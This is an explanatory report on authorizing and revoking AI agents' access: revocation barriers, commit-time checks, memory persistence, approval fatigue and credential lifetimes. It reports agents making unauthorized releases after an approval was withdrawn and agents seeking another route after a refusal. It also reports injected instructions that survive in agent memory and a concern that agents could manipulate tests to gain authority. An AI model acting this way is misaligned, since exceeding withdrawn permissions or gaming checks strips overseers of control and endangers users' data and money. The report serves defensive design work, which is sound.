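Stopping even a single agent is difficult. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that in current agent frameworks, a tool call from a cancelled run could take effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that once the software running an agent accepts a stop request, it must start no more tools, send no more requests to the model, withdraw any open approval requests and stop the agent's helpers.

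### Revoking a grant across services

Zhu and Wang propose a way to establish that a withdrawn grant can no longer cause anything new to happen. It has four steps.

1. **Retire the grant.** The issuer permanently records that this version of the grant has ended, and refuses to issue or extend anything under it. The same record fixes which services must take part and which messages are already on their way. Work authorized earlier can still go through at this stage.
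2. **Block it at each service.** Every service that can make a lasting change adds a barrier to its own log. It refuses any request under the old grant that arrives after the barrier, and writes a receipt for each relevant request it accepted before. Each service relies on its own order of events, so nobody has to compare clocks.
3. **Account for work in transit.** Two services can both truthfully report empty queues if one checks just before sending a message and the other just before receiving it. Every message therefore has a unique identifier and must have exactly one recorded ending: a participating service accepted it, a barrier rejected it, or it expired.
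4. **Reach a verdict.** The verdict is "quiescent" if the old grant has no remaining way to cause a new change, "not quiescent" if some of its work is still live, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. The passage of time alone never turns either of the last two into the first.

The shared worker in the paper's example can continue under grant B, but only after a new authorization decision that doesn't depend on grant A. A verdict of "quiescent" doesn't reverse actions already taken. If the payment program paid the false invoice before its barrier went up, the company would still have to recover the money.

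Zhu and Wang wrote 17 test cases with an expected outcome for each, and all 17 came out as expected. Some of the expected outcomes were failures, so this doesn't mean that the method blocked 17 attacks. In the main comparison, a worker process scheduled a change, acknowledged a cancellation, and then tried to make the change anyway. The change went through in both cases with cancellation alone, and in the one case where the issuer retired the grant but the service had no barrier. When the issuer retired the grant and the service had a barrier, the service refused the change in both cases. Two other cases had missing evidence, and both correctly ended as "indeterminate".

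A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records the researchers had deliberately altered. But the tests used no outside services, and the "changes" were harmless entries in a local file. The tests therefore support the claim that the program follows its design, but they can't establish that a real bank or queue would provide the barriers and receipts it needs.

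The method's main limitation is that every service the grant can reach must take part. If the company's bank offers no way to check on old requests, block them or make them expire, the verdict will stay "indeterminate". Zhu and Wang argue that no other method could do better with the same evidence, because a bank with a pending payment and one without could look identical from outside.

Suppose the payment program sends a request to the bank and gets no reply. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), revoking the grant can prevent a second attempt, but it doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. Until the bank confirms the outcome, the company should count the money as possibly spent.

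Blocking a grant at each service can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a test system with eight gateways, servers that check each agent's tool calls against a stored copy of its permissions. A revocation notice went to two receivers, each responsible for passing it on to four gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and saved the notice, but the researchers had used a firewall rule to stop one of them from reaching its gateways.

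Those four gateways kept accepting the withdrawn permission, and 112 of 225 calls took effect. The share was the same in all 30 repetitions because the researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the gateways that were cut off, so it doesn't estimate how often revocations fail in practice. After the researchers removed the firewall rule and the notice arrived, no further calls took effect.

Liu and colleagues separate a revocation into six stages:

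1. The issuer records it.
2. The sender queues a notice.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver saves it.
5. Every gateway enforces it.
6. No forbidden change occurs during a set period.

The first four stages of the failed test succeeded, so a company that treated the saved notice as the end of the process would have thought it was safe.

A repeat of the test used a working agent, based on GPT-4.1 mini, that chose its own next steps in ten file and database tasks. The revocation came just after the agent's first tool call. When the revocation notice reached the gateways, they refused all 31 later calls. When the notice stopped at the receivers, the gateways allowed 344 later calls, which made 145 changes. The agent made more calls in the second case partly because nothing stopped it, so the two totals should not be compared as rates.

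### Checking permission at the last moment

A service can also recheck permission when a change becomes permanent. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this commit-time authorization. It covers a gap that can remain when PORTICO closes a grant, because a call that passed its first check may still be waiting to take effect.

Suppose an agent prepares a software release and the owner then withdraws the only approval for it. The software and its destination haven't changed, so a service that checks only those will install the release. Under commit-time authorization, the service must find at least one complete justification containing:

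- an approval that is still valid and covers this exact change
- any facts the approval depended on, such as the version of a file, which must still be true
- confirmation that any required earlier steps have finished
- a match between the approved change and the request
- permission to use this route, which the company may have withdrawn by cancelling a branch of the work

The parts have to come from the same justification. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for it but later revokes that approval. A service that checked each part separately could combine the valid approval 3 with the current version number from approval 4 and go ahead, although no valid approval covers version 8.

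The service must check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step, or someone could withdraw the approval in between. This is harder when another service keeps the approvals. That service then issues a single-use reservation for the exact change, and the service making the change uses up the reservation as it does so. The reservation is a short-lived credential and can outlast the approval behind it. If it lasts ten seconds, a change can go through for up to about ten seconds after someone withdraws the approval, plus a small allowance for clock differences.

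Santos-Grueiro tested the check with coding agents that fixed bugs and released the fixed code. After the agent had read its approval to release to the production system, the test withdrew that approval without telling the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each ran four times under each of two conditions. When the release service checked only the code repository's state, all 12 unauthorized releases went through, and the code passed its tests every time. When the service also checked the approval, no unauthorized releases went through. In 11 of these 12 runs, the agent instead released to a staging system for which it had separate approval, as instructed.

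The 12-to-0 result follows from the design, much like the results for scoped tokens. Two smaller models also took part but rarely published anything. The more informative finding is that agents often don't notice on their own that an approval has been withdrawn. In a separate set of 36 runs per model, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorized change in 25 when nobody told it that circumstances had changed, and in one when it received a notice. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the number fell from 30 to zero. A notice can still arrive too late, so it can't replace the service's own check.

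Similar problems have occurred in products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for three agent products, covering flaws that have all since been fixed. In 12, the product did something the user's approval had never covered. In the other five, the product still accepted an approval after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting an approved script. Remembered approvals can fail in the same way. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concerned one product, OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such flaws are.

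The check can also block useful work. When 16 requests to change the same record were made at once, only one succeeded, because the first change produced a new version that the other approvals didn't cover. The check added little delay, since getting a reservation and using it took about 50 milliseconds in total.

To protect the company from the false invoice, the payment program would have to check at noon whether the match was still authorized. Someone would have to specify every fact that authorization depends on, and every payment would have to pass through the check.

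### What the next session reads

Neither a barrier nor a final check removes what an agent has already learned. Many agents save transcripts or notes so they can resume work, and a new session may read these records with a new, valid token.

Saved text can include secrets that nobody meant to save. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes an audit of agent session logs that found credentials from ordinary tool output. In one case, an agent ran a debugging command that listed a computer's running programs, and one line of the output contained a key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 20 test tasks in which sensitive data gets into an agent's memory file. The agent reads that file at the start of every conversation, so an innocent question about earlier debugging work can make the secrets reappear.

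In the same way, the invoice agent could copy the deployment key into its notes during the December audit and still have the key in January. Confidential information other than credentials can resurface too. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a test in which an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on the first day and retrieves it on the fourth while drafting an operations report.

Instructions can also survive. In another group of tests in the study of Claw-like agents, a document contains a hidden line such as "include secrets: true", which the agent saves as an ordinary note. When the user later asks for a review of settings, the note makes the agent more likely to show passwords it should hide. The first session's token may have expired by then, but the attacker doesn't need it because the agent uses the later session's token.

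This weakens safeguards that consider one session at a time, such as the Agents Rule of Two. The company might let one session read suppliers' mail and another draft payments, so that neither has a dangerous combination of permissions. But if the sessions share notes, a supplier could send an instruction that the first session writes into the notes and the second carries out.

Stored preferences can expand an agent's authority even without an attacker. *Always-On Agents*, by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, describes how a preference for fast checkout could, over many conversations, become permission to skip confirming purchases. The effect resembles that of a remembered approval, although the user never approved a rule for skipping confirmation.

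Deleting the original note may not correct this. Ding and colleagues point out that its contents may also have reached summaries, search indexes, saved procedures and other agents' memories. A permanent log of where each item came from would help someone find those copies, but it would also make the information harder to erase completely.

Researchers have focused much more on helping agents remember than on controlling which memories may influence their actions. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 72 (about 17%) dealt with authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action. Retrieving stored information was covered in 269, and rolling back its effects in 27.

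The collection of 435 works is not a census, and a second person's classifications agreed with the original ones only about three-quarters of the time on the category that includes authority. But most of the searches looked for work on authority, deletion and recovery, so the shortage of such work is probably not due to the searches overlooking it. None of the works reported how often an agent recovered after its stored information was corrupted, or what the recovery cost.

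## When is a long-lived account justified, and how can it be limited?

A company that gives its invoice agent a new credential every morning has to run an issuer, write the issuer's policy, and decide who responds when the agent needs something the policy doesn't cover. For some agents, this work is hard to sustain. A long-lived account is easiest to defend when the agent's needs are narrow and predictable, when nobody is present to approve requests, or when the system the agent works with accepts nothing else. Even then, the company has to keep the account from accumulating permissions.

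### What session credentials cost

Narrow credentials lead to more approval requests, because the agent reaches their limits more often. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but many people don't read them. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) screened 16 people for a user study. Only three read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

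Careless approval can do damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files partly to the way users reviewed actions. In 80 of the 105, the user had turned on a mode that approves everything, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. Most approval prompts in products show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

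The number of approval prompts depends on the work. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) used the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo to test designs that tie each approval to a specific effect. The agents finished every task, with simulated approvers answering all the prompts. There were 0.75 prompts per task on average, ranging from 0.3 to 1.6 across types of work. At the average rate, someone who gives an agent four tasks a day would see three prompts, and someone supervising agents that complete 200 tasks a day would see 150.

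Li and colleagues built Conleash to reduce approval prompts without making each approval too broad. It describes each tool call by where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the call changes. When a call needs approval, the user chooses how far the approval extends, such as to one file or everything in its folder. Later calls run without a prompt only if they fall within that scope. For example, permission to email a brochure to a customer would not cover emailing the payroll file to a stranger.

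In the user study, 41.9% of calls ran without a prompt because they fell within a boundary the participant had already approved. An ordinary "Always Allow" button also removes prompts, but it doesn't limit which files or recipients the approval covers. Participants gave lasting approvals in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons, which suggests that people are more willing to give a lasting approval when they can limit it. These percentages are rough because the study had only 16 participants.

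Conleash also allowed 98.3% of harmless calls on a benchmark of 984 sequences, but this is weaker evidence about real use because a language model generated the sequences and the researchers derived the correct answers by simulating Conleash's own approval process. They then replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, in which 291 calls went beyond what the user had approved. Conleash caught 278 of these calls and tool-wide approval caught none, although the researchers again counted the calls using their own definition of a boundary.

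Conleash has two drawbacks for everyday use. A language model has to classify each call, which took 4.69 seconds on average. Its rules also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", so approvals could still accumulate over months, though each would be narrower than permission to use a whole tool.

Approval prompts are little use when an agent runs at two in the morning and no one is there to answer them. *AI Identity* describes CIBA, a standard way for a program to ask an absent user for consent, as unable to keep up with autonomous agents. SpruceID, which builds digital identity software, proposes that requests for extra access include enough context for someone to review them later. This works if the job can wait until morning. Otherwise, someone has to approve the access in advance, which gives the agent standing access if the approval has no end date.

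Session credentials also depend on the issuer, and 1Password's figure for disruptions from credential problems doesn't separate out issuer failures. If an agent renews each token halfway through its life, it always has at least half a lifetime left to keep working when the issuer fails. It could therefore work through an outage of up to two and a half minutes with five-minute tokens, 30 minutes with one-hour tokens, and four hours with eight-hour tokens. Shortening the lifetime to give a thief less time also leaves the company less time to repair the issuer.

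Some older systems accept only static keys. A company can store such a key in a gateway, a separate program that accepts the agent's short-lived token, checks the request, and calls the old system itself. The agent never receives the key, so it can't leak it. But the long-lived account still exists. Parkinson and colleagues warn that tool servers can use the full scope of the credentials they hold. A gateway can too, so a mistake in its checks could expose everything the key permits.

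The drawback that is hardest to avoid comes from tasks that nobody can plan in advance. In Parkinson and colleagues' GitHub example, the user first asks the agent to summarize issues, then to fix a failed build, which needs write access. The task after that may need another repository. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are built to look for another route after a refusal. If the agent also holds a broader permission, it may use that instead.

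### Three positions on standing access

Some people argue that agents should have no standing access. An agent would then have permissions only while it was working, so none could go stale, and a forgotten agent would lose its access without an administrator having to remember to remove it. Relying on administrators to remember failed even at the well-staffed organization in the snowball study.

The main objection to replacing long-lived accounts with session-scoped credentials is that an unattended agent still needs a lasting right to request tokens, and the policy granting that right can expand just as a service account's permissions do. Companies that sell replacements for static keys, such as Teleport, benefit if customers make the switch.

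Others would keep service accounts and manage them with tools companies already have. Privileged-access software can grant extra permissions for a limited time, with or without a person's approval, and related products list accounts and attach policies to them. Staff already know these tools, which can also manage the accounts that older systems require. Saviynt, for example, sells a platform that covers people, machines and privileged accounts.

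This position has some official support. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies advise organizations to manage agents within existing security frameworks, including identity and access management, rather than as a separate discipline. But they warn that controls meant for people don't always work for autonomous agents. According to *Inside the New Joint Cyber Agency Guidance on Agentic AI*, a commentary on a personal website, agents fit existing frameworks less well than most new technology does. For instance, a review of the invoice agent's permission list would miss its access to the deployment key.

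A compromise is to give each agent a lasting identity but only short-lived authority. The company can then follow the agent's actions across sessions and cut off its access in one place, without leaving a permanent key for someone to steal. The draft standard by Kasselman and colleagues proposes a version of this. HashiCorp, which sells the credential store Vault, has added support for SPIFFE identities, so it also has a commercial interest in this approach.

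Under this compromise, the agent can change while its identity stays the same. A new model, tool or saved instruction may alter its behaviour, yet the issuer will grant it the same permissions. The compromise still seems the best default of the three, because it removes the permanent key without requiring a person at every run. It doesn't limit scope, so the company also needs a way to stop the policy from granting more permissions over time.

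### A ceiling that performance can't raise

One tempting approach is to give an agent more authority as it proves reliable. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) allow this only below a fixed limit. When a user approves a grant, it sets:

- a ceiling on the effects the agent may ever have under that grant
- the permissions that are active at the start
- the changes to the agent or its work that the grant can survive

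After that, the rule is

active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling

The agent can give up permissions freely. It can also gain permissions, up to a ceiling, by meeting a condition in the grant, such as passing certain tests. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang require this limit because an agent often produces the evidence of its own success. If a hijacked agent could earn unlimited authority by passing tests, it would have a reason to manipulate the tests.

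Suppose the company sets the invoice agent's ceiling at `mail.read`, `ledger.write` and `supplier.read`. The agent might start with the first two and gain `supplier.read` after an independent check of its work. It would still need a new grant to draft payments, even after a year without errors.

The list of permitted changes deals with the problem of a lasting identity. If the agent changes in a way the list doesn't cover, the monitor suspends the grant, even if the agent hasn't requested anything new. Relevant changes include a different model, a new tool, a sub-agent, and outside text that becomes a lasting instruction. The work can also change. A coding agent that moves from testing code to publishing it may keep the same model and tools, but its next action has more serious consequences.

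Zhang and Zhang prove that no protected effect can exceed a ceiling a user has approved. Their proof assumes that a monitor checks every relevant action, correctly identifies everything the action could cause, and is beyond the agent's control. For example, a monitor that treats `ledger.write` as only a change to a record would miss the payments the write can trigger. Sub-agents must also stay within the authority their parent can pass on.

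The design has not been tested, and someone still has to choose a ceiling low enough to offer meaningful protection but high enough not to interrupt useful work.

### Charging for access

Parkinson and colleagues propose what they call elastic least privilege, in which an agent pays for extra access from a budget. It starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow others from a wider set chosen by its owner. Each loan, or lease, has a time limit. The cost is roughly

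cost per minute = multiplier × total weight of borrowed permissions

In the example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The multiplier comes from the Agents Rule of Two and depends on how many of three risky properties the session has had: untrusted input, sensitive data, and an outside or state-changing channel. The price is 1.5 times the basic price after one property and three times after two. The issuer refuses any permission that would add the third. Repeated requests raise the price further.

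The agent sees these prices while it plans. In one simulated task, it reads code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute to find out why a build failed. It then borrows write access as well, at a combined 14 units a minute, fixes the code in six minutes and returns both permissions. The total is

6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units

If it had borrowed both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have spent 240 units.

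Another simulated task includes a prompt injection. The agent starts borrowing read access to one private repository a minute, and the ninth request would exceed the budget. The issuer combines that request and the next 21 into a single question for the owner. It also refuses the agent's attempt to publish the code, because the session has already had both untrusted input and private data. Both still count after the agent returns its permissions, because the private code may still be in the agent's context.

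The ceiling stops the leak. The budget only limits how much private code the agent can reach and for how long, and by the time it runs out, the agent has had access to eight private repositories. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and have not tested whether a model would use its budget sparingly. An attacker could also use up the budget to block legitimate work.

The design only works if the issuer controls every route the agent can use. The issuer could withdraw `drive.read`, but it could not stop the invoice agent from using a deployment key the agent had already copied. The Rule of Two would also forbid the `supplier.read` permission that the agent's duplicate check needs. To run that check, the company would need a separate session that receives only cleaned-up data, or an exception from the owner.

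### Expiry, re-approval and ownership

Simpler controls can also slow the growth of an account's permissions. A company could remove permissions that an agent hasn't used for a set period, but a 90-day rule would remove `drive.read` long before the agent needed it for the next annual audit. Under elastic least privilege, the company could take `drive.read` out of the baseline but keep it in the wider set of permissions the agent may borrow, so the agent could use it for a few days in December. Someone would still have to review that wider set, or old permissions would accumulate there.

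Parkinson and colleagues also suggest the reverse, prompting the owner to consider making a permission permanent when the agent borrows it often. Frequent use shows that the agent needs the permission, but not that it is safe to grant permanently. Past approvals are even weaker evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people may approve the same request repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

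A company could also require new approval when an agent's tools change. The software would record the list of tools at approval and suspend the grant if the list no longer matches. This would catch the accounting server's new tool for merging suppliers, but it would miss the connection to the payment program and any tool whose name and description stay the same while the service behind it changes. A company could instead require approval after any change to the agent, but Zhang and Zhang point out that this would reject many harmless changes.

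Giving each agent its own account, a named owner and an end date is less ambitious and easier to start with. Separate accounts prevent the invoice agent from inheriting the expenses agent's permissions, and the end date means someone has to decide whether the work should continue. *AI Identity* cites a finding that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate identities, so this would be a big change for many. The approach fails if the owner leaves without a replacement or renews every account without reviewing it. An account can also accumulate permissions before its end date. Abrupt expiry can stop a job people rely on, so the owner needs a warning in time to decide.

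### What official bodies advise

The joint guidance from six agencies says that organizations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An invoice agent that can trigger payments would be hard to fit within that advice, even if its token expired after an hour.

One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the invoice agent's history. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and checks its permissions only when it is first deployed. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The agencies also warn about keys that never change or that several agents share. They recommend checking permission at each action, because an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision that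 the system never rechecks.

In a summary of the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends introducing agents gradually, with human oversight and continuous monitoring. In July, it also recommended logging, alerts for unusual behaviour, and ways to interrupt or halt an agent where necessary.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing for Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), the NCCoE still describes a potential project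 and asks for comments on what it should produce, so companies can't yet treat the project as a set of instructions. In a post based on the comments, NIST says many of the problems with agents' identities have existed in identity systems for decades, and warns against returning to outdated security practices.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for agentic applications, with advice on reducing each one. *AI Identity* describes the list as useful for orientation but says it doesn't specify authorization controls that a company could directly implement.

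### Three agents

The right balance depends on who is present, how predictable the work is, and what happens if access fails. The table gives one reasonable arrangement for each of three agents.

| | Interactive coding assistant | Nightly reconciliation job | Always-on operations agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting access | Its own identity | The right to request one fixed kind of token | Reading server status and restarting failed servers |
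| Short-lived access | One repository for one task | `mail.read` and `ledger.write` for one hour | Changes to one server's settings |
| What needs a person | Publishing code or opening another repository | Any other permission | Deleting data or changing its own monitoring |
| When access ends | With the task | After a year, unless the owner renews it | At a regular review, or when someone halts the agent |

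The coding assistant has the weakest case for a long-lived account, because its user is there to extend its access. GitHub already lets applications obtain tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. The assistant should have its own identity, so that it can't pass as the engineer and skip a second approval, as Kiro did. To keep approval prompts manageable, it can run tests and edit files in the current repository freely, but ask again when the work moves from testing to publishing. Any approvals it remembers should cover particular files and recipients rather than whole tools, and expire when the project ends.

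The nightly job is the invoice agent run at two in the morning. Nobody is there to approve anything, but the access the job needs barely changes, so the company can write a short fixed policy in advance. If the agent finds a possible duplicate supplier, it can leave the invoice and an explanation for a clerk instead of requesting `supplier.read`. This delays that one invoice by a few hours.

If the accounting system accepts only a static key, a long-lived account is defensible for this job. The account should belong to this agent alone and have only the two permissions, and the key should be kept in a gateway where the model can't read it. The payment program also needs a limit on the total it pays. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attack that split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time without such a limit and never with one. Surapani and colleagues consider such limits one of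 the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

The operations agent has the best case for some standing access. It watches the company's servers day and night, and the issuer may be among the systems it has to repair. If it needed a new token to restart the issuer, it could be locked out during an outage. A permanent credential for restarting servers avoids this, but it should not allow the agent to delete anything, and every use should alert someone. The agent should get permission for riskier changes by lease, and only while it is working on a particular fault.

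An agent that never stops also has no natural end to its session. Server logs can contain text from outsiders, so under the Rule of Two, the agent would face more and more restrictions until it could no longer make the changes its job requires. The company can prevent this by discarding the agent's context after each incident and starting a new session, without carrying over notes that might contain hidden instructions. Restarting one of many identical servers may count as the low-risk work that the six agencies allow, but rebuilding a production environment does not, even if the agent's permission expires within minutes.
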